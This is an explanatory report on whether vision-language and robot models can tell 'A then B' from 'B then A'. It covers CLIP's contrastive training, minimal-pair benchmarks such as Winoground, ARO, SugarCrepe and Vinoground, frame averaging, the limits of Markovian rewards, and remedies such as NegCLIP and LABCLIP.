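# Do Vision-Language Models Distinguish "A then B" from "B then A"?

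## Order, embeddings and how agents use them

Vision-language models are neural networks that process images or video together with text. People use them to search footage and answer questions about it, and to help specify tasks for robots and software agents. Many robot tasks have steps that must happen in a certain order. Detecting that order is a narrower ability than understanding video in general, and whether a model can do it depends on the kind of model and on what "order" means.

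Take the instruction "put the apple on the tray, then the banana", and its reverse, "put the banana on the tray, then the apple". The two sentences contain the same words. If a robot carries them out properly, both end in the same scene, a tray with an apple and a banana on it. The whole difference sits in the middle, where for a while the tray holds one fruit, and it matters which. A model that treats a sentence as an unordered heap of words loses the difference on the language side. A model that only gets the last frame loses it on the visual side. (When Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave a robot this pair of instructions, it often kept to the order of its training demonstrations.)

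### Embedding models and generative models

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to an image, a video or a text, so that related items lie close together. The best-known model that works this way is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both put out vectors of the same length, so one can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The usual matching score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

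$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

CLIP acquires its embeddings by contrastive training. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the similarity of every image to every caption. That gives N real pairs and N² − N wrong pairings. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers the rest. *DiffCLIP* (2025) writes out the loss. With unit-length image vectors $u_i$, caption vectors $v_j$ and scores $S_{ij}=u_i\cdot v_j/\tau$, it amounts to

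$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction grows when image *i* matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and the second grows when caption *i* matches its own image better than the other images. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss penalizes mismatched pairs that score close to the correct pair.

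During training, the model only has to tell the correct image-caption pairs from the wrong pairings that happen to be in the batch. A picture of an apple on a tray will mostly share its batch with captions about dogs, weddings and football, and the model can reject all of those by checking which objects appear. Order hardly matters unless somebody adds hard negatives, which are wrong examples made to closely resemble the right one, such as the same caption with its events swapped.

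CLIP is an embedding model, which turns each input into one vector and compares two inputs with a single multiplication at the end. A generative model takes in the frames and the text together and writes an answer, for example to the question of which fruit went on the tray first. This difference matters for order because an embedding model finishes processing the video before the caption comes in, so whatever it keeps about the sequence has to fit into that one vector. A generative model can relate individual words to individual frames while it works out the reply.

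Embedding models and generative models have become harder to separate. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, the main subject of *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh, 2026), is an embedding model built from a generative one. It still gives one vector per clip, so this report groups it with CLIP, however capable the underlying network is. Conversely, one can compute a matching score from the probabilities a generative model assigns to its answers, as *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) does with GPT-4.1.

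### Goals, rewards and robot policies

An agent's policy is the function that turns what it observes into its next action. A policy can be given its goal as an embedding of an instruction, or of a picture of the wanted result, alongside the camera image. If the two fruit instructions had exactly the same embedding, training could not make the policy behave differently for each in the same scene. If the embeddings differ a little, the policy can in principle learn to respond to the difference, but only from training data in which the correct action depends on it.

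Embeddings can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a high score. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP as the reward model. Their basic reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the current image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They tried to teach a simulated humanoid eight poses, and it learned five with a 100% success rate, including kneeling and the splits. A single image is enough to tell whether the robot is kneeling, unlike in the apple and banana example.

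Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turn the similarity into a yes-or-no signal. They compare the current image with the goal sentence and a set of other goal sentences, then convert the similarities into probabilities. If the goal's probability passes a threshold, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Their policy receives the goal in language as well as the similarity reward. RoboCLIP, an earlier method they describe, instead compares an embedding of the whole video with the task description and gives one reward for the whole attempt, so the middle of the video can affect the reward.

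The third use does not involve a similarity score. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy made by training a pretrained vision-language model further on robot demonstrations so that it outputs movements. It executes a short sequence of movements, takes in new images, and repeats. The VLAs that Fang and colleagues study include OpenVLA-OFT, which has 7 billion parameters and is built on the vision-language model Prismatic, and π0, which has 3 billion and is built on PaliGemma. A VLA receives the instruction as a few dozen tokens, alongside hundreds or thousands of image tokens, rather than as a single vector, so it has access to the word order. That order may still not affect the movements, because demonstrations in any one scene usually cover only a few tasks, which makes the image alone a good predictor of what to do next. If a VLA places the fruit in the wrong order, that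 therefore does not show that its base model confuses the two sentences.

### What studies mean by "order"

Researchers on this topic use one word for several things, and people often quote a result about one as if it covered the others.

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 test items in which two captions use the same words in different arrangements, like "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The images are stills and need not show any event. Still, a model that fails this test may also fail to distinguish "A then B" from "B then A", since a text encoder that ignores word order cannot tell them apart. Captions can also differ in word order but describe the same sequence of events, as in "He watches TV before he eats" and "before he eats, he watches TV". A good model should give these two nearly the same embedding.

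Motion direction is whether one action runs forwards or backwards, such as a door opening or closing, or a hand pushing or pulling a cup. Oyama and colleagues test it with clips and their reversed copies, which contain the same frames.

Event order is which of two or more distinct events happens first. It is the kind of order that matters most for an agent with sub-tasks, the steps of a longer job. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests generative models on sampled video frames, gives the strictest definition. The frames must establish that both actions occurred and that one ended before the other began. If a lamp is off and a notebook closed in one frame, and the lamp is on and the notebook open in the next, both actions occurred, but the frames don't show which came first. The correct answer is "unclear", even if one order seems more natural.

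Playing a video backwards doesn't quite test event order, because it also reverses the direction of motion. The fruit video in reverse shows a hand taking the banana off the tray and then the apple, rather than putting down the banana and then the apple. A model could pass by noticing only that the hand removes things.

Some benchmarks mix the senses too. *Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024) contains 500 pairs of short natural videos whose captions use the same words in a different order. In 257 pairs the order of actions changes ("the man eats then watches TV" against the reverse), in 160 an object changes (water turning into ice, or ice into water), and in 83 the camera's view changes. Oyama and colleagues describe Vinoground's pairs as differing only in event order, which is fair for the action pairs but not for object changes such as water turning into ice.

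### Constraints beyond "then"

"A then B" is the simplest temporal constraint, and real instructions contain others. "Put the apple and the banana on the tray in any order, then carry it to the table" has three sub-tasks and permits two of their six possible sequences. This instruction is a partial order, meaning a set of "this before that" rules that leaves some pairs of steps unranked. The number of permitted sequences grows quickly. With four sub-tasks and only the rules "A before B" and "C before D", six of the 24 sequences are correct. If a reward compares the agent's behaviour with a video of one of those six, it may well score the other five lower, even though they are also correct.

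Other constraints don't describe a sequence of finished steps. In "Hold the button until the light turns green", an event in the world determines when the action should end. An agent can satisfy "Don't touch the banana before the apple is on the tray" by doing nothing, even though the instruction resembles "apple, then banana".

Feng and colleagues use only two actions and three possible answers: A first, B first, or unclear. "Unclear" means there isn't enough evidence to tell which action happened first, whereas "in any order" means the actions may happen in either order. A model could handle one of these without handling the other.

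### Scoring a minimal pair

The standard test of order uses a minimal pair, which is two videos or two captions that differ only in the order of their content. A pair of videos, $V_{AB}$ and $V_{BA}$, can be combined with a pair of captions, $C_{AB}$ and $C_{BA}$. An embedding model then assigns a similarity *s* to each of the four video-caption combinations. Thrush and colleagues defined three scores for this arrangement using still images, and Zhang and colleagues applied them to video.

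The text score asks whether each video matches its own caption better than the other caption:

$$s(V_{AB},C_{AB})>s(V_{AB},C_{BA})\quad\text{and}\quad s(V_{BA},C_{BA})>s(V_{BA},C_{AB})$$

The video score (the image score, in Winoground) asks whether each caption matches its own video better than the other video:

$$s(V_{AB},C_{AB})>s(V_{BA},C_{AB})\quad\text{and}\quad s(V_{BA},C_{BA})>s(V_{AB},C_{BA})$$

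The group score counts a minimal pair only if all four inequalities hold.

If the four similarities are random numbers, each inequality holds half the time. The two inequalities in the text score involve different numbers, so they are independent and chance is ½ × ½ = 25%. The same is true of the video score. The group score requires both correct combinations to score higher than both wrong ones. Four random numbers can fall in 24 orders, and the two correct combinations take the top two places in 4 of them, so chance is 4/24, or 16.7%. This differs from the product of the text and video chances because the group score's inequalities share numbers. Zhu and colleagues prove the general version for *k* images and *k* captions.

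Chance is lower for generative models than for embedding models. Zhang and colleagues ask generative models four separate two-choice questions per pair, two that show one video with both captions and two that show both videos with one caption. A model that guesses at random gets all four right with probability 1/16, about 6%, but the benchmark lists 16.67% as chance for every model. A group score of 10% is therefore below chance for an embedding model but above chance for a generative one.

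Scores below chance are common on these tests (CLIP's group score on Winoground is 8%), but they don't mean that a model has learned the opposite order. The invented similarities below show how such scores can arise.

| Model's behaviour | $V_{AB},C_{AB}$ | $V_{AB},C_{BA}$ | $V_{BA},C_{AB}$ | $V_{BA},C_{BA}$ | Text | Video | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction to order | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | fail | fail | fail |
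| One caption scores higher for both videos | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | fail | pass | fail |
| Reacts strongly, matches backwards | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 | fail | fail | fail |
| Matches correctly | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 | pass | pass | pass |

The two middle rows are order-sensitive, meaning that the output changes when only the order changes, but neither row gets the order right. So if a model's embeddings change when the events are swapped, they carry some information about order, but that information may be the wrong way round or too weak to matter.

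Any four such similarities can be written as their average plus three effects: *r*, the amount by which one video scores above average whatever the caption; *c*, the amount by which one caption scores above average whatever the video; and *d*, the amount by which the correct combinations score above average. Passing the text score requires *d* > |*c*|, passing the video score requires *d* > |*r*|, and passing the group score requires both. In the table's second row, *c* is 0.015 and *d* is 0.005, so the model's bias towards one caption is stronger than its signal for the correct match. Oyama and colleagues point out that a model that favours one caption for both clips always fails the group score, and a model that does so consistently will score well below the 16.7% expected from random numbers.

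For an embedding model with unit-length vectors, *d* equals a quarter of the dot product between the difference of the two video vectors and the difference of the two caption vectors. So *d* is small if the two videos have nearly the same embedding, if the two captions do, or if both pairs differ clearly but in unrelated directions.

Zhu and colleagues think the group score is too harsh, and propose counting a pair as correct when the two right similarities add up to more than the two wrong ones. This requires only *d* > 0, so the table's second row would pass. Under this rule, SigLIP-B16, a contrastive model like CLIP, goes from 10.25% to 67% on Winoground. Chance also rises, from 16.7% to 50%, so a good part of the jump comes from the easier test. Still, the model goes from below chance to above it, so the weak signal seems to be real.

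Whether a weak signal is useful depends on the task. The looser rule relies on knowing that the two videos and two captions match one to one. An agent normally has one instruction. If the similarity serves as its reward, the relevant comparison is between different behaviours under that instruction, which is what the video score tests. By that standard, the model in the second row is good enough, since for "A then B" the right video has a similarity of 0.32 and the wrong one 0.31. But these invented videos differ only in order. In an actual training run, the lighting, camera angle and gripper position also vary, and any of them could easily change the similarity by more than 0.01.

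## What averaged frames and single-image rewards cannot express

Averaging a video's frames into one embedding discards their order, and a reward that scores one image at a time has a closely related problem. A better image encoder would not remove either limit, because both follow from simple arithmetic.

### Averaging the frames

CLIP encodes single images, so anyone who wants to use it on a video has to combine several image vectors into one. The simplest way is to average them, which Luo, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP4Clip*, call mean pooling. If the frames have embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and $\pi$ is any reordering of them, then

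$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{\pi(i)}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i$$

because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

A panel has a green button and a red button, and a two-frame video shows each one pressed in turn. The frame with the green button pressed has the embedding (1, 0), and the frame with the red button pressed has (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.8, 0.4) in either order, so a caption with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with both the green-first and red-first videos. Any other caption is also equally similar to both. A model that averages frame embeddings therefore gets zero on the text score, the video score and the group score for a minimal pair made of the same frames in two orders.

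The proof only covers videos that contain the same frames. One fruit video has frames with an apple alone on the tray and the other has frames with a banana alone, so their averages can differ. *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) averages the CLIP embeddings of 32 frames per video and states that CLIP has no sense of action order "by construction". This holds for shuffled frames but is a little too strong for tasks whose intermediate scenes differ. To get the order right in those tasks, though, the model would still have to match "apple, then banana" more closely to pictures of a lone apple than to pictures of a lone banana, and it's not obvious why it would.

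Averaging is still used because it does well on the usual benchmarks. Luo and colleagues compared it with two methods that process the frame embeddings in sequence, an LSTM (a recurrent network) and a transformer. On MSR-VTT, a set of 10,000 short videos, averaging ranked the correct video first for 42.1% of captions, the LSTM for 41.7% and the transformer for 42.0%. They recommended the sequential methods only for larger datasets. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) still averaged eight frames per clip when they trained on 22 million videos, and found the method surprisingly effective. But as Oyama and colleagues point out, MSR-VTT's captions mostly describe what is visible, so a good score there is weak evidence that a model captures the order of events.

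### Adding up single-image rewards

Rewards from CLIP run into the same sum. The basic reward of Rocamonde and colleagues is the similarity between the instruction and the current image, and the agent learns to maximize its return, the total over time:

$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at time *t*, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting (γ = 1), two behaviours that produce the same images in different orders have the same return.

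This is almost the same computation as scoring an averaged video. The dot product of a caption with the average frame equals the average of the caption's dot products with the single frames. The cosine then divides by the length of the average vector, which doesn't depend on order either. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest encoding videos instead of images to go beyond goal-based tasks. If the video encoder averages its frames, the reward still won't depend on their order.

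Discounting breaks the tie, but in an unhelpful way. Suppose the instruction is "press the green button, then the red one", and that the image with the green button down scores 0.28 and the image with the red button down scores 0.24. With γ = 0.9, the returns are

$$\text{green, red: } 0.28+0.9\times0.24=0.496$$

$$\text{red, green: } 0.24+0.9\times0.28=0.492$$

The agent does better by pressing green first, which happens to be correct. The gap of 0.004 is (1 − γ) times the difference between the two scores, so the better order depends only on which image scores higher. If the instruction is reversed and the text encoder gives it nearly the same embedding, the scores hardly change and the agent still does better by pressing green first, which is now wrong. To get both instructions right, the encoder would have to give a higher score to the image of whichever button the sentence mentions first.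 There is no good reason to expect this, because a picture of a pressed red button illustrates both sentences equally well.

The reward also fails to favour pressing both buttons. With the same numbers, an agent that holds the green button down for both steps earns 0.28 + 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.532, more than either sequence earns.

The yes-or-no reward of Baumli and colleagues also depends on a single image, but it could fail differently. If their set of goal sentences contained both orders of the button task and the two sentences had the same embedding, each would get an equal probability of at most one half. With a threshold above one half, the agent would never receive a reward for either order.

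### Scenes that keep a trace

Single-image rewards can handle some ordered tasks. For "apple, then banana", a hand-written reward could give 1 for an apple alone on the tray, −1 for a banana alone and 2 for both. Over two steps without discounting, placing the apple first earns 3, placing the banana first earns 1, and placing the apple and then waiting earns 2. The correct order earns the most because the image after the first step shows which fruit the robot placed first. A similarity score could work the same way if the apple-alone image scored sufficiently above the banana-alone image under this instruction, and below it under the reversed one.

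Buttons that spring back leave no such trace. Let *g* be the score of an image with green down and *r* the score of an image with red down, and consider the four ways to make two presses. Any images of the idle panel add the same amount to all four, so they can be left out. For "green, red" to be the best behaviour, it has to beat "green, green" and "red, red":

$$g+\gamma r>g+\gamma g\;\Rightarrow\; r>g$$

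$$g+\gamma r>r+\gamma r\;\Rightarrow\; g>r$$

The two cannot both hold, so no scores make the correct sequence the best one, whether they come from CLIP, a much stronger model, or a person who knows exactly what the task is.

The policy also needs the missing information. The panel looks the same before the first press and between the presses, so an agent that sees only the current image cannot know to press green first and red second.

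A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state (and perhaps the current action and next state), and non-Markovian if it depends on the history. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) gives "Collect key A before key B, then go to door" as an example of a non-Markovian reward. In the Minecraft-inspired navigation task of *DeepDFA* (2026), the image shows which item the agent is standing on now but not which items it visited earlier. The usual remedy is to store the missing history outside the image. *RM-VLM* (2026), for instance, tracks the task's progress with a reward machine, which is a small finite-state machine.

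### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied in general which tasks a Markovian reward can express. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A reward expresses the task if the returns it produces agree with that set or ranking. They proved that each of the three definitions includes tasks that no Markovian reward can express.

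Their main example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies use each action in exactly one state. In terms of the panel, suppose a display shows whether the agent is making its first or its second press, and the instruction is "press both buttons, in any order". Write $R_1$ for the reward on the first press and $R_2$ for the reward on the second. The two acceptable sequences have a combined return of

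$$[R_1(\text{green})+\gamma R_2(\text{red})]+[R_1(\text{red})+\gamma R_2(\text{green})]$$

Together, "green, green" and "red, red" have the same four reward terms as "green, red" and "red, green", so the two pairs have the same combined return. The two acceptable sequences therefore can't both have higher returns than the two unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount or how actions lead from one state to the next doesn't help.

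With the display in place, "green, then red" is easy to express by rewarding green on the first press and red on the second. No Markovian reward captures the looser instruction, "in any order". Someone training a single robot could work around this by picking one acceptable order and rewarding only that, but this would not work for scoring attempts by many robots.

Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The four acceptable policies are always going left, always going right, always going up and always going down. No reward that depends only on the current position and move makes exactly those four policies the best.

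To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. Random sets of policies don't much resemble human instructions, so the fractions are weak evidence about household robots. The proofs also assume a finite environment and deterministic policies that depend only on the current state.

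For a known finite environment, they also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A related theorem is more worrying for general-purpose reward models. It shows that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

Some ordered tasks can still be expressed, as the fruit example shows. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues proved their result with one counterexample for each type of task and did not give general conditions for when a reward exists.

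### Why contrastive training seldom requires order

Averaging frames can't explain why a model would confuse the sentences "A then B" and "B then A", because CLIP's text encoder is a transformer that processes words in sequence and could represent their order. More likely, training does little to make it represent that order.

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argue that large caption datasets rarely require a model to distinguish captions that use similar words. In a typical batch, a model that recognizes the objects can therefore find the right caption without using word order. They tested this claim by shuffling captions.

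A rough calculation shows how little a model is penalized for ignoring order. Suppose a model recognizes objects perfectly but ignores order completely. If no other pair in the batch has the same objects, its loss can be close to zero. If the batch also contains the reversed version, the two captions tie, so the correct one gets a probability of at most one half and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If this happens to one pair in 10,000 (an invented figure), ignoring order adds an average of about 0.00007 to the loss, and almost any improvement in recognizing objects would lower the loss by more than that.

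Larger batches are more likely to contain similar pairs. Bolya and colleagues give this as a reason for doubling their batch from 32,000 to 64,000 pairs, which raised accuracy on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet by 0.6 points. But a larger batch still won't include reversed captions if the dataset has none.

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that, when all values of a feature are equally common, an encoder that ignores the feature can reach the same minimum loss as one that distinguishes its values. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) proves a similar result for CLIP. Under its assumptions about how images and captions arise, a text encoder can be optimal for the training objective and still fail to separate a caption from one with its objects or attributes swapped. "Apple, then banana"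 and "banana, then apple" differ by such a swap. These theorems show that a model can ignore order and still be optimal for training, but they don't show that it will ignore order.

Studies of training support the same conclusion. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) concludes from experiments that contrastive training mainly learns the easiest features that suffice for matching images with captions. In *Concrete Jungle*, Im, Madhwal and Gupta (2026) analysed the gradient, the signal that adjusts the model's weights, and found that easily distinguished pairs dominate it. So even when a batch contains two captions that differ only in order, the model may learn little from the difference.

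*ViTAL-X* (2026) makes the same diagnosis for video, that models lower the loss by using static content. It creates hard negatives by rearranging a clip's own frames and changing the text to match, so recognizing objects no longer helps. This can work only if the encoder can use frame order. If it averages separately encoded frames, the original and rearranged clips have identical vectors, and training cannot separate them.

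*No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) offers a partly different explanation. It attributes the problem to long captions, which a model can match without learning how their parts fit together, and to the final pooling step, which compresses each input into one vector. Its method aligns short pieces of the caption with the image and uses the text to determine which parts of the image to pool. Without hard negatives, this improved results on tests of how objects and attributes combine. Those tests use still images, so the results don't show what would work for events, but they suggest that a lack of reversed captions is only part of the problem.

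### Encoders that process frames together

A single vector can encode order. If the first button frame has a weight of 0.4 and the second 0.6, instead of one half each, "green, red" becomes (0.76, 0.48) and "red, green" becomes (0.84, 0.32).

Transformers need some information about position to distinguish the order of frames. Without it, rearranging the input frames only rearranges the outputs, and averaging those outputs loses the order. Adding a position vector to each frame embedding before averaging doesn't help, because the sum is the same in any order. The network must combine each frame with its position nonlinearly before averaging, as the transformer of Luo and colleagues can. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) proves that sufficiently large transformers with trainable position information can approximate any continuous function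 from one sequence to another on a bounded set of inputs, including functions that separate "A then B" from "B then A". The theorem doesn't establish whether any given model learns such a function.

Many current video embedders belong to this more capable class. *MVEB* (El Assadi, Solomatin and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, and the largest group was embedders built from multimodal language models. One of them, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, ranked first on text and video. It combines information across frames inside the network, so the averaging proof doesn't apply to it. Yet when Oyama and colleagues compared its embeddings of clips with those of their reversed copies, the average cosine similarity was 0.95. Averaged frames would have given exactly 1, so the embeddings do contain some information about direction, but only experiments can determine whether it is enough to pick the right caption.

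## Caption-reordering tests on image-text models

The simplest experiments on order keep a picture fixed and rearrange the words of its caption. Researchers began running them on CLIP and similar models in 2022. Because of the early results, people often say these models treat a sentence as a "bag of words", a collection with no order. More recent work supports only part of that description.

### Winoground

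Four experts wrote the captions for Winoground's 400 items and searched a commercial photo library for matching images. Thrush and colleagues tested twelve models, some in several versions, and every one had a group score below chance. CLIP had a text score of 31% and an image score of 11% (chance is 25% for each), and a group score of 8%. Crowd workers, who saw one photograph and one caption at a time and judged whether the two matched, had a group score of 85.5%.

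The best model, VinVL, scored 14.5%. Unlike CLIP, it processes the image and the caption together, but that was evidently not enough by itself, at least in a model trained on about two million images (CLIP was trained on 400 million).

Thrush and colleagues also labelled the captions by their number of main predicates, which is roughly the number of separate statements. "Water is in a bottle" has one, and "left is blue and right is red" has two, as does an instruction like "do A, then do B". CLIP's group score was 1.9% on the 108 items with two predicates, or two items, compared with 10% on items with one. People did better on two-predicate items than on one-predicate items. The captions built most like "A then B" were therefore especially hard for CLIP, although they also tended to be longer.

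A low score can have other causes. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) pointed out that many items require abilities besides combining words correctly. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) reports that 19.5% of the items require complex reasoning about the image and text, and 12.5% have unusual wording.

### Shuffled captions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 test cases, each pairing one image with a choice of captions. The relation cases swap two objects, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". For an image of a horse eating grass, the model BLIP gave the second caption a probability of 81%. The attribution cases swap two properties, such as the colours of a jacket and the sky.

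The other two parts, COCO Order and Flickr30k Order, take captions from two standard photo datasets and rearrange them in four ways. An invented caption shows what each does:

| What changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | a small dog behind a green chair |
| Nouns and adjectives trade places | a green chair behind a small dog |
| All other words trade places | behind small dog a a green chair |
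| Blocks of three words move | chair a small dog behind a green |
| Words move within each block | dog a small green behind a chair |

The model must score the original caption higher than four altered versions, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. CLIP scored the original highest for 46% of the COCO captions and 59% of the Flickr30k captions. FLAVA, another image-text model, did so for only 4% of the COCO captions and 13% of the Flickr30k captions, so it usually scored a scrambled caption highest.

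These models had done well on the usual retrieval benchmarks, which require finding an image's caption among thousands, or finding the image that matches a caption. To test how much word order contributes to retrieval, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in every caption. BLIP ranked a correct caption first for 81% of COCO's test images with the original captions and 69% with the shuffled ones. CLIP fell from 50% to 34%. The researchers call such losses marginal, which seems fair for BLIP but generous for CLIP, which lost about a third of its correct answers. Still, 34% is far above chance with 5,000 images, so most of what CLIP needs for retrieval is in the words themselves. Some of the loss may come from the strangeness of scrambled text rather than from the missing order.

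### Training on swapped captions

If ordinary batches rarely contain captions that differ only in order, one remedy is to add some. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this with NegCLIP. For each caption, a program swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases. A batch of *N* images then has 2*N* captions, and for image *i* the loss becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{S_{ij}}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{S^-_{ij}}}$$

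where $S_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity of image *i* to real caption *j*, and $S^-_{ij}$ is its similarity to the swapped version of caption *j*. The minimum loss of ln 2 for ignoring order now applies to every image, not just to a rare few. NegCLIP also adds a closely similar image, with its captions, for each image in the batch.

They trained an existing CLIP model this way for five epochs on COCO. As a control, they trained another copy on COCO without the added negatives. The table gives accuracies in percent.

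| Model | Relation (chance 50) | Attribution (chance 50) | COCO Order (chance 20) | Flickr30k Order (chance 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59 | 62 | 46 | 59 |
| CLIP, further trained on COCO | 63 | 65 | 36 | 50 |
| NegCLIP | 81 | 71 | 86 | 91 |

More training on ordinary captions lowered the order scores. Adding captions whose words had been swapped to the training nearly doubled CLIP's score on COCO Order, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 75% to 72%.

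Training a model to reject captions with swapped words has two weaknesses. A swapped caption never has an image of its own, so it is always a wrong answer, and the model can lower its loss by giving odd-sounding captions a low score with every image, without checking what the image shows. Noun swaps can also leave a caption true. "Grapes and olives on a plate" describes the same plate as "olives and grapes on a plate", so training the model to reject it teaches the model to respond to word order even where order doesn't change the meaning.

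### Rejecting captions without looking at the image

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how well models can do on ARO from the text alone, using a grammar checker and Vera, a model that estimates whether a statement is plausible. The grammar checker picked the original caption in 74% of COCO Order cases and 76% of Flickr30k Order cases, while the best of 17 CLIP models reached 45% and 52%.

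ARO allows this because it tests one image at a time. In terms of the bias *c* towards the original caption and the matching signal *d*, a model choosing between two captions passes whenever

$$c+d>0$$

so a general preference for well-formed captions is enough, even if *d* is zero. Winoground's second image, for which the other caption is correct, rules this out.

This objection undermines high scores more than low ones. CLIP did worse than a grammar checker, so badly written alternatives can't explain its failures. They could, however, explain much of NegCLIP's gain. Its results on single relations point the same way. NegCLIP scored 100% on "eating" and 98% on "riding", where the swapped caption is usually absurd. On "to the left of" and "to the right of", where both versions sound equally sensible, it scored 50%, no better than guessing. (COCO captions may also rarely mention left and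 right, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive.)

Hsieh and colleagues built the SugarCrepe benchmark to remove text cues that let models pick the right caption without the image. They had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions, and people removed any that were still true of the image. They then selected a subset in which two text-only models, a grammar checker and the plausibility model Vera, rated the wrong caption higher as often as the right one. Both models therefore score about 50% on the benchmark, which has 7,512 cases with two captions each. SugarCrepe has no scrambled captions, because scrambled text is rarely fluent.

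The 17 CLIP models scored between 51% and 67% on cases that swap two objects, and between 50% and 75% on cases that swap two attributes. People scored 99% and 100%. The version of CLIP that NegCLIP started from scored 61% and 64%. With only 246 object swaps, the sampling error is about three points, so 61% is probably better than chance, but not by much.

NegCLIP's advantage over training on COCO alone shrank too. It was 25 points on swaps made by the older rule-based method (94% versus 69%), but only about four on SugarCrepe's swaps (75% versus 71%). SugarCrepe controls only for grammar and plausibility, and Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that other clues in the text could remain.

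In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox also judge that hard negatives and architectural changes have not fully solved the problem. They suspect that properties of the training data are responsible.

### What each encoder keeps

All of these tests compare a caption with an image, so a failure could mean that the text vector lacks the information, that the image vector lacks it, or that the two store it in ways that don't match. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) separated these possibilities using computer-generated scenes, such as a red cube next to a blue sphere. Given the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, CLIP chose the correct one 56% of the time on one set of scenes and 50 to 51% on two others.

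They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property directly from a frozen embedding. One probe, for example, predicted the colour of the cube. The test scenes used combinations of object and colour absent from the probe's training data. With eight colours, guessing gives about 12% accuracy. The probes reached 96% on CLIP's image embeddings and 100% on its text embeddings.

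This result is weaker than the comparison with 12% suggests. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained control encoders to register which attributes were present but not which object had them. Probes on those encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for text, so for text the more informative comparison is 100% against 85%. If an encoder kept no pairing information, the probe could only guess between the two colours in the scene and would be right about half the time, so the controls probably kept some too.

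A second experiment gives firmer evidence that CLIP's image vectors record which colour belongs to which shape. The scenes contained green spheres and red cubes, and half also contained one red sphere. The red sphere adds no new colour or shape, so a list of the features present would hardly change. A linear classifier on the image vectors still detected it more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene, while matching the images to captions performed at chance.

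So the vectors often contain the information, but cosine similarity barely reflects it. The differences between image vectors and the differences between caption vectors probably point in unrelated directions, which keeps the matching signal *d* small. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the directions used by the image and text probes and found a cosine similarity of only 0.20 on the cube-and-sphere scenes.

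The proposed remedy, LABCLIP, leaves both encoders unchanged and multiplies the text vector *t* by a trained matrix *A*, so its score with an image vector *v* becomes $v\cdot At$. The matrix was trained with swapped captions, as in NegCLIP. This raised the similarity of the probe directions to 0.75, and the accuracy of choosing the correct caption on new scenes from 58% to 95%. Text plausibility can't explain the improvement, because a blue cube with a red sphere is as plausible as a red cube with a blue sphere.

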